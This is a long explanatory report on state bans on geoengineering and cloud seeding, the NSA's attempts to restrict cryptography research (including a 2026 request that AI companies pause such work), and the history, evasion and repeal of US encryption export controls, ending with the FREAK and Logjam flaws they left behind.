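Part of the support for bans comes from believers in "chemtrails", who think that the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals sprayed on purpose. The trails are condensation from engine exhaust. Hester and Segall estimate that about one American in ten believes in chemtrails. Campaigners against vaccines have helped to organise the push for bans. Other supporters object, more reasonably, to anyone altering the weather over their farms without asking them.

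Florida's law is the best documented of the three. It prohibits releasing chemicals or equipment into the air "for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, weather, climate, or intensity of sunlight". The Florida Senate's bill summary, *Geoengineering and Weather Modification Activities* (2025), lists the penalties and duties. A violation is a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Aircraft operators face the same prison term but a maximum fine of only $5,000. Since October 2025, publicly owned airports have had to report monthly on any aircraft equipped to modify the weather, or lose state funding. The environment department must take reports from the public and investigate those that warrant it. The law also removed the department's authority to do its own research on weather modification.

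In July 2025 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wrote to airports reminding them of their new duty. He said that toxic particles "being sprayed into our atmosphere" were harming Floridians, and suggested that cloud seeding might have contributed to the floods that had just killed at least 135 people in Texas. A company had seeded clouds there more than a day before the floods, but meteorologists told Tuquero that seeding could not have produced a storm of that size.

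By early March 2026 the department had received more than 20,000 claims of weather modification from the public, roughly eighty a day since the law took effect, and had found no evidence to support any of them (Ritchie 2026, *Florida gets over 20,000 weather modification claims*). A spokesperson said that many people had mistaken ordinary clouds or aircraft trails for something deliberate.

So far, the law has changed the behaviour only of airport managers, state investigators and residents who photograph the sky. If legislators hoped to reassure the public, 20,000 reports in eight months suggest that they haven't. Some of the law's supporters could fairly answer that they wanted to prevent future projects rather than catch present ones, and the law may still deter someone. Richard Lind, an aerospace engineer at the University of Florida, also thought the law was more about "a future issue"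 than anything happening now.

### The states that want more rain

In the West, governments pay people to seed clouds. By 2024 the current and planned spending of nine states added up to $20 million or more, mostly to relieve drought. Private companies are joining in, including Rainmaker, which was testing cloud-seeding drones in southern Idaho in September 2025.

Hester and Segall name five states that have both a cloud-seeding programme and a proposed or enacted ban on solar geoengineering (Idaho, Texas, Utah, Wyoming and North Dakota), and warn that a loosely worded bill could outlaw the state's own cloud seeding. The Wyoming legislature's analysts estimated that under one proposal the environment department would spend half a million dollars a year to "monitor airspace". None of the three states with a general ban in force is among the five. Bans have passed where almost nobody would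 miss the activity, so the absence of cloud seeding in Florida should not be credited to a ban.

Hester and Segall want states to issue permits instead of imposing total bans. They argue that a total ban prevents a state from distinguishing trivial experiments from serious ones, setting conditions, or requiring monitoring and published results. Their model bill, written for Texas, would leave existing rules on cloud seeding alone and require a permit only for releases into the stratosphere above a set amount. Applicants would need liability insurance and a plan for stopping in an emergency. The state would give 60 days' notice, hold a public hearing and keep an open register. Permit holders could not change the rainfall in any county by more than ten per cent. Anyone who went ahead without a permit could face penalties of up to $50,000 a day.

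Permits make sense where people want to modify the weather, as the western states have shown with cloud seeding. The case for them is weaker elsewhere. Florida's licence system produced no more oversight than its ban has, because nobody applied. A permit office would also have as much trouble as the police finding someone who released particles secretly. And people who think nobody has the right to alter the sky will not accept a procedure for approving it.

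Hester and Segall also warn that broad bans could criminalize scientists who only run climate models. This may be true of some bills, but Florida's law covers releases into the air, so running a computer simulation seems legal there.

### Reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering is the part of this field where a ban might one day stop a large intervention. The best-known method would put reflective particles in the stratosphere, as some volcanic eruptions do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for two years. Herzog and Parson say that such methods could be hundreds or thousands of times cheaper than cutting emissions for the same cooling, and that at least a dozen countries could probably act alone. The cooling would not undo all the harm from greenhouse gases, and it could disturb regional weather or damage the ozone layer.

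The international rules are weak. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a nonbinding decision that expressed concern about climate engineering and urged governments to oversee it. ENMOD would apply only to hostile use. Herzog and Parson concluded in 2016 that a country was largely free to try solar geoengineering over its own territory or the high seas, subject to general duties such as assessing the environmental impact.

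Researchers have mostly kept to computer models and laboratory work anyway. Public funders have been reluctant to support outdoor trials. The organisers of one British experiment, which would only have sprayed water, cancelled it after complaints about poor consultation and conflicts of interest. A few small experiments elsewhere went ahead, some with private or unrestricted money, some under unclear rules, and some because the people running them concealed their purpose.

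Startups have been bolder. In January 2023, Mexico's government announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, after an American company released balloons there containing sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective droplets. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency has demanded information from at least one startup that released the gas. The agency was reviewing its powers in July 2025, but a year later it had issued no rules specific to solar geoengineering.

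Private opponents may act before governments do. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) reports that a conservative group called The GeoFight is preparing to sue companies that want to reflect sunlight. The group's leaders dispute mainstream climate science and claim without evidence that aircraft are spraying communities with toxins. Unlike most of Florida's 20,000 suspects, the companies it plans to sue do intend to change the climate.

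## Could the US government keep cryptography research from being published?

The US government stopped very little academic cryptography research from being published. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried several times in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but it had no clear legal power over professors' papers, and its boldest attempts failed when the researchers protested. In late 2026 the agency reportedly persuaded three AI companies to pause their own cryptography research, which it had never managed to get universities to do.

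### What encryption does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In older systems the sender and receiver had to share the same key in advance. A government can send keys to its embassies by courier, but a shopper can't send one to every shop. Public-key cryptography solves this problem by giving each person two linked keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key will unscramble it. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) explains that the padlock in a web browser shows that encryption is protecting the connection.

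A toy version of RSA, a public-key method invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows how this works. The owner multiplies two prime numbers, say 2 and 11, and publishes the result, 22, together with the number 3. To send the message "5", the sender raises 5 to the power 3, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 15. The owner raises 15 to the power of a private number, 7, divides by 22 and gets a remainder of 5, the original message. Anyone who knows that 22 is 2 times 11 can easily work out the private number. Real keys commonly use a product more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to find its two primes or proved that none exists. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption "shaky".

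*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the NSA's three main worries about open research. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency couldn't break, or notice that their existing codes were weak and replace them. Published work might also help them attack American codes. Some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing new equipment to last until 2030, so one published insight could compromise machines meant to be used for decades.

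The agency risked losing valuable intelligence. During arms talks in 1972, it deciphered the Soviet Union's confidential negotiating positions (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). But banks and other businesses increasingly needed good encryption, and Wallerstein acknowledged that too much secrecy could leave the economy open to sabotage.

### A letter and two secrecy orders

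In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, was planning a symposium with several papers on new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, a member who worked for the NSA but gave only his home address, wrote to warn the society that the talks might break the law on arms exports.

The warning had some basis in law and practice. The law classed some cryptography as a munition and restricted technical information about it as well as the equipment. Officials had applied such restrictions to open scientific meetings inside the United States, reasoning that foreigners in the audience might carry the information abroad (National Research Council, *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy*, 1996).

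The IEEE went ahead anyway. Martin Hellman and his colleagues at Stanford University, whose work on public-key cryptography was on the programme, consulted the university's lawyers and gave their presentation. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' support if they were prosecuted. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Pierce says the letter "sent a chill through the conference", but the research still spread.

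The government had more power over inventors. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist there. About six months later the Patent Office barred him from disclosing the invention to anyone except federal agents, under threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order included no reason, end date or information about whether he could appeal. Carl Nicolai and fellow engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and lifted the restriction on the scrambler that October.

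These two inventors were unusual in having their secrecy orders lifted so quickly. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders in forty years, and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified. The Patent Office had to issue an order whenever an agency said that, in its opinion, disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". However, the orders applied only to people who sought a patent, so a professor willing to give up the patent rights to an idea could avoid them by publishing it instead.

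### Control through grants

In 1975 the NSA also claimed that it alone could fund research in cryptology, the study of making and breaking codes. Lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, found no basis for this claim. Two years later an NSF official agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but said the foundation would not accept objections without reasons.

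The arrangement faced a test in 1980, when Inman told the NSF that publishing the likely results of two proposed projects would seriously harm national security. The applicants were Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, and Inman suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. The NSF funded both anyway. If a result might need to be secret, Adleman's grant required him to hold it back for up to sixty days while the government reviewed it. If officials classified the result, he would have to help them secure his notes. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated its own. It said the condition was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

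Pierce concluded that the NSA had gained control of the foundation's cryptology funding. That seems too strong, because the foundation paid for two projects the agency had warned against. But the foundation did give the agency a chance to see sensitive results first.

### Voluntary review

In March 1979 Inman warned in a speech to an association of military communications specialists that private research could expose American codes and prompt foreign governments to change theirs. The following year the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida.

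The group first considered making researchers submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication. It rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

Compulsory review might not have survived in court either. An internal Justice Department memo had concluded that the government could not constitutionally use the arms export rules to review such papers before publication. American law is stricter about nuclear weapons. Information about making them is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. But even that rule was hard to enforce when other people could work out the same idea. A judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and the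 order was lifted after a newspaper printed similar information.

In 1981 the group proposed a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would return the manuscripts promptly and, as far as secrecy allowed, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the advice or refuse to take part. Davida voted against the plan. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

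By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It had security concerns about two, and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Wallerstein mentions no paper that the review kept from being published. The whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good share of authors seem to have taken part. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, could slip through, and it expected the danger to grow as businesses drew more researchers into the field.

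Pierce judged in 1984 that the voluntary system had failed, and he wanted Congress to authorise limited compulsory review. In 1996, however, the National Research Council reported that the voluntary review was still running, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that there had been no lasting chilling effect on academic research. The system gave the agency early warning with little burden on researchers, but it could not stop an author who wanted to publish. Nobody seems to have formally abolished it. It probably lost importance because the field grew beyond the small group of colleagues who had agreed to it, while the main dispute moved to the export of encryption products and source code.

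### The NSA asks AI companies to stop

In 2026, the agency again worried about a blockbuster. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the government that their AI models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption (VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

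On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

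The two companies replied on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that did not mention a pause. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet, had promptly told the government, and had restricted access to the findings. The companies said they would not publish their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies also promised more safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

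In a Reuters story of 7 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed people said that all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request. The story also reported that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of the two people said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. A day earlier, VandeHei had written that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement defends testing models for these abilities before release, so the companies may have stopped some kinds of work and continued others.

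The NSA is also considering longer-lasting rules, according to the same two people. Staff at AI companies might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any important code-breaking result first. It also wants to limit how far paying customers can use AI models to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would be a particular problem for companies that employ foreign experts, and some foreign cryptographers could be forbidden to read their own work once officials classified it.

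These requests go well beyond the review of the 1980s, when the NSA asked to see papers that researchers had already written. The agency now seems to have asked companies not to make the discoveries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done and who sees the results.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure, including time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it. But she argues that people should trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that hostile governments will keep looking for weaknesses whatever American companies do. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products,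 but many others share her view. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts think research controls would harm national security.

Goldwasser's argument doesn't fully address the fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the work. Careful disclosure can't protect a discovery that a spy has already copied from a company's computers. Pausing the research can prevent such a theft, as long as nobody else makes the same discovery.

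### How many people could find the same thing?

In 1982 Wallerstein counted only a few dozen cryptography researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The NSA could contact nearly all of them, which made voluntary review practical. But they worked mainly with mathematics, so the NSA could not withhold anything they needed. Their number also grew as universities trained more students.

In 2026 perhaps three American companies do most of the leading work, so the NSA has fewer people to persuade. But at least two of the three separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones. Another company could join them by building a capable enough model, without first training a generation of cryptographers. If it then released the model without safeguards, its customers could search for weaknesses too. Christopher Soghoian,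 a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

A pause could still be useful if it gave people time to replace vulnerable encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, and sooner in their most critical systems. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If the gap is the same for breaking codes, a Chinese laboratory could find similar weaknesses before the two companies have finished.

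## How was the US ban on exporting strong encryption evaded, and why was it dropped?

Americans got around the ban on exporting strong encryption by posting free software on computer networks, printing source code in books and hiring programmers abroad. The Clinton administration dropped most of the controls in January 2000, under pressure from software companies and from a Congress that was close to relaxing them itself. Until then, the controls had kept strong encryption out of much mass-market software. Some of the weak encryption that companies shipped instead still put websites at risk in 2015.

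The NSA had failed to get legal power over cryptographers' papers, but the government could still control what companies sold. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) argue that export rules limited encryption inside the United States as well as abroad. They know the subject well but had taken a side. Whitfield Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, and both he and Susan Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in exporting encryption.

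### How the control worked

After the Second World War the United States had two systems of export control. The Commerce Department handled "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the State Department handled munitions. The munitions list included tanks, body armour and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". A company that wanted to sell such software abroad needed a licence for the particular product and customer.

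Licences took weeks or months. Software companies often sold through dealers and didn't know who the final customer would be. For dual-use goods, officials had to consider whether a foreign buyer could get the same product elsewhere. The law on munitions had no such test, so officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer would go to a German firm instead.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed that products using either of two RSA methods would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, for example, offered an international version of its web browser with 40-bit keys and an American version with 128-bit keys.

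Making two versions was expensive, and foreign customers could tell from the stronger one that they were getting second best. According to Diffie and Landau, the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Many companies therefore had good reason to sell the weak version everywhere, so the export rule affected Americans too.

### What a longer key does

A 40-bit key is a string of forty 0s and 1s, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. Someone who intercepts a message and has no better method can try one key after another until the text makes sense. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to find. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

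In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found the 40-bit key to a message encrypted by Netscape's international browser. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and two supercomputers.

The best-known 56-bit system was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified information. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a specially built machine that cost less than $250,000 and tried about 90 billion keys a second. The foundation was a little lucky to find it after searching only about a quarter of the possible keys. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would take to try them all.

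| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 trillion trillion | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 120 billion billion years |

An attacker using ordinary computers can't guess a 128-bit key, however much money they spend. These figures apply to shared keys. RSA keys have to be much longer because an attacker can look for the two prime numbers the key is made from instead of guessing. Export versions commonly used 512-bit RSA keys.

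Even 40-bit encryption could have caused the NSA trouble if many people used it. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to keep. An encrypted message stands out when few people use encryption, so the agency can record it, but widespread encryption forces the agency to store a great mass of messages that it can't yet read. Short keys helped the NSA, but it also benefited when people used no encryption at all.

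### Free software and scannable books

The most famous evasion began in 1991, when the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. An acquaintance posted it on US computer networks, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for years but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

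Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the government's decision not to prosecute Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. MIT Press had published PGP's source code in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not challenge the book. Prosecuting Zimmermann over a program that a university press was selling in print would have been awkward, but nobody outside the investigation can say whether this decided the matter.

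In 1997 the company that then owned the encryption program PGP printed the source code of a new version in books and had them sent to Europe. About seventy volunteers scanned thousands of pages and corrected the scanning errors to rebuild the program. This was lawful because the export rules covered encryption source code on a disk or a website but not on paper. Officials had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but they did not restrict the PGP books.

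Diffie and Landau report that few people who put free encryption software on the web complied with the export rules. Most researchers ignored them. The government could threaten a large company, which had a known address, customers and profits to lose, but a program written together by volunteers in several countries had no single owner to threaten.

### Strong encryption from abroad

Companies could have encryption software written in another country, but the rules restricted the technical help Americans could give foreign programmers, so a firm couldn't safely send its own engineers abroad to do the job. In 1999 RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary with two local programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had already written SSLeay, a free program for encrypting web traffic and the ancestor of OpenSSL. The subsidiary could sell what they wrote without an American export licence.

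Sometimes foreigners only had to unlock strong encryption that American companies had already shipped. From 1997 the government let browser makers offer 128-bit encryption to foreign customers of approved banks, so the international browsers contained strong encryption that worked only with those banks. An Australian program called Fortify enabled it for other sites.

Foreign companies also undercut the ban by making their own encryption products. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a George Washington University survey, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 such products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey found in December 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

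The German company Brokat built a business on the difference in export rules by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's exported browsers. Within four years it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software, according to a 1998 report by advisers to the US government, which Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but the company used it to win customers for its other products.

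Critics thought foreign encryption products made the controls pointless. Wolfe, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the controls "futile". Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complained that the administration kept changing its argument. By his account, officials first said that there were no foreign products, then, when surveys found hundreds, that the products were no good.

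The survey doesn't settle the question, partly because Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, helped pay for it. More importantly, it counted products, not users. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets. A foreign ministry that wanted strong encryption could buy it, but most people used whatever encryption came with their browser.

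### Letting the government keep a key

The government also tried to allow strong encryption while keeping a way to decrypt it. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own permanent key, which the government would split into two halves and store with two federal agencies. With every call, the chip sent an encrypted copy of that call's key, which officials could recover using the two halves. Police with legal authority could then listen to the call.

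The scheme was voluntary, and few people wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could also defeat the monitoring. The chip used a 16-bit check to recognise a genuine block of data, so a computer could generate random blocks until the chip accepted one, which would take about 65,000 tries on average. The chip would then encrypt the call as usual, but the false block would be useless to the police.

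In 1996 the administration instead offered to let companies export 56-bit DES products during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let the authorities obtain a user's key. Diffie and Landau say officials avoided the older term, "key escrow", because it had gained a bad reputation. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length after a single review.

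Lotus had found its own compromise earlier that year. The international version of its Notes software used 64-bit keys, but it sent 24 bits of each key in a form that only the NSA could unlock. The NSA therefore had to guess only the other 40 bits, which made its search about 17 million times easier than anyone else's.

Such arrangements were hard to sell abroad. The government's advisers reported in 1998 that foreign officials and rival companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. This was false for most products, but American policy had made it easy to believe. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey from a coalition of civil liberties groups, found that many countries had rejected key escrow and that France had dropped its system. In September 1998, before its own two-year offer had expired, the administration relaxed the rules on 56-bit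 products whether or not the maker had promised key recovery.

### What the courts decided

No final court judgment ended the controls, although people often remember the courts as having struck them down. Three Americans challenged the controls as a violation of free speech, and two appeals courts accepted an important part of the argument.

In 1994, an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier. The department said he could. But when he asked about a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book, the department said the disk was a munition. Karn mocked this distinction in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (Karn, 2000), since foreigners could type in the code from the book.

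The government won the first case, *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1996). Judge Charles Richey ruled that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing which items belonged on the munitions list. He assumed for the sake of argument that source code was protected speech, but found that the government was restricting the disk because of what it could do, not because of any idea it expressed. He also found it reasonable to treat the disk differently from the book, since typing or scanning the printed code took more effort. Karn argued that the restriction was useless because foreigners could already get the same code. Richey refused to examine this argument, saying the question was a foreign policy judgment for the President.

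Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the rules got further. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had noticed that they controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string of fixed length. He thought the distinction was absurd, so he wrote Snuffle, a short program that could turn a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, instructions in English for writing it and his academic paper about it. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said the paper had not needed a licence after all.

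In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Ninth Circuit, 1999), a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two to one. By then the rules defined "export" to include posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach, unless the person took precautions to keep them out. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the government was making scientists get permission before they could speak. The government set no clear standard for refusing a licence, could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and allowed no appeal to a court. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software expresses no ideas. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that encryption code was mainly a tool and that most people wanted it for encrypting data.

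On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its May ruling so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. The government changed its rules, and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but he lost in 2003 because the judge found that he no longer had standing to sue, according to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a summary in the Clearinghouse's archive of civil rights cases.

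Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. He sued, and a district judge ruled against him. In *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000), another appeals court reversed that decision and held that the constitution protects source code as speech. It added that the government would have to show that the harms it feared were real and that the rules would reduce them. But national security might still outweigh free speech, and the court left the district court to consider that question under the new rules.

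Karn let his case end as moot after the rules changed in January 2000, writing that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". The lawsuits probably mattered most as a threat. Diffie and Landau say officials feared a Supreme Court ruling against controls on source code, and changing the rules let them avoid one.

### Why the government gave in

The first big change, which was partly administrative, came at the end of 1996, when President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Some of the staff moved with it, so exporters doubted that much would change. The Justice Department also joined the export control process, and officials began to justify the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles.

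Diffie and Landau think this new argument backfired. Police want to read a particular suspect's messages, usually with a court order, while intelligence agencies want to collect foreign communications secretly and in bulk. As officials designed their proposals around what police needed, the proposals became less useful to the intelligence agencies, which defended them less vigorously.

Meanwhile, expert advice was turning against the policy. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose sixteen members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended that the government allow easy export of DES and relax the other controls gradually. Many opponents of the controls had expected the panel to side with the administration, because so many of its members had worked for the government.

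Companies wanted to go further, and by the late 1990s they had a strong case. Online shopping and banking needed encryption, and customers had come to expect 128-bit keys. The government, also a large buyer of software, wanted to save money by using ordinary commercial products, but companies had little reason to build strong security into products they couldn't export.

The administration tried to get other governments to impose similar limits on their companies. In 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to stop restricting exports of mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. This implied that members would control anything stronger, which some had not done before. But each country applied the agreement as it saw fit. A report for the European Parliament then drew attention to Echelon, an American-led system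 for intercepting communications, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. European governments became much less willing to help limit encryption that could protect against such spying.

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to relax the controls since 1996, but never had enough votes to override the veto Clinton promised. In 1999 one of these bills passed all five House committees that had to consider it. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced on 16 September that the administration would change the rules itself. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. By acting first, the administration also kept the power to tighten the rules again without asking Congress.

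The government seems to have relaxed the controls before Congress or the courts could force it to, since the bill never became law and the Bernstein ruling never took effect. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the RAND research institute, instead attributes the weakening of the controls to legislation and free-speech cases.

The new rules came into force on 14 January 2000. A company could export a "retail" product with a key of any length after one government review. If the government didn't respond within thirty days, the company could start shipping. Anyone could post open source code on the web after notifying the Commerce Department. Officials kept tighter control of sales to foreign governments and of products for protecting large communications networks, which mattered most to the NSA. That summer the European Union freed trade in encryption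 among its members and close partners, and the United States then dropped the licence requirement for exports to the same countries.

### What remains in 2026

Encryption is still on the US export control lists in 2026, but companies can export most ordinary encryption products to most countries without a licence. They often classify the products themselves and may have to send the Commerce Department a yearly report. The department reviews more sensitive products, such as powerful network equipment and code-breaking tools, before companies export them. Some sales to foreign governments still need a licence, as do most sales to heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. Encryption designed for military use is still controlled as a munition.

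Diffie and Landau had objected that making programmers report open source code served little purpose, because the NSA presumably watches the web anyway. In 2021 the Commerce Department ended this requirement for code that uses standard encryption methods.

### Did the controls work for a while?

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, but they conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Vermeer also thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although the people who most wanted it, including those who worried the government most, could still get it.

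The controls lasted forty years, but they had few civilian sales to prevent until the 1970s, because hardly anyone except governments wanted encryption before then. They were first tested hard in the 1990s, when companies and their customers did want it, and they seem to have held back large software makers for several years. Netscape, for instance, already had 128-bit encryption, but the browser it sold abroad limited most users to 40 bits.

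The controls probably weakened encryption more than they reduced its use. After 2000, browser makers quickly gave foreign customers strong encryption, but most websites still didn't use it. Encrypted pages didn't make up more than half of those loaded in Firefox until about 2017. For years, website owners had to pay for certificates and do extra work, and many saw no need for encryption.

Whether the controls succeeded depends on whose messages the government wanted to read. Weak encryption in ordinary software would have helped the NSA collect routine foreign communications. Delaying strong encryption by even a few years could have been valuable, though the agency has not published enough for outsiders to judge how valuable. The controls did much less to keep strong encryption from determined criminals or hostile governments, who could download PGP or buy a foreign product.

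### The weak keys that stayed behind

The restrictions also left flaws in the software that protects the web. In the 1990s, programmers added "export-grade" options to the protocol that browsers and websites use to agree on a key, so that American websites could communicate with foreign browsers that could use only weak encryption. Many websites still accepted these options fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring them.

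In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a public wifi network, could alter a browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website would reply with a 512-bit RSA key, which some browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted despite having requested a stronger one. The attacker could then break the key by finding its two prime factors, in about seven and a half hours and for roughly $100 in rented computing. Many websites used the same weak key for long periods, so one calculation could expose many visitors. At the time of the announcement, 36.7 per cent of the web servers whose certificates browsers trusted would still supply such a key.

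Two months later another group announced Logjam, which used a similar trick against Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another public-key method. In Diffie-Hellman, the two sides agree on a secret by calculating with a large public prime number. In the export-grade version the prime was only 512 bits long, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. They estimated that this would work against 7 per cent of the million most popular websites that used encryption.

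Browser makers and website owners fixed both flaws after the announcements, and no real attack using either is publicly known. The US government doesn't deserve all the blame, because engineers could have removed the export-grade options at any time after 2000. But without the controls, nobody would have had much reason to add them.

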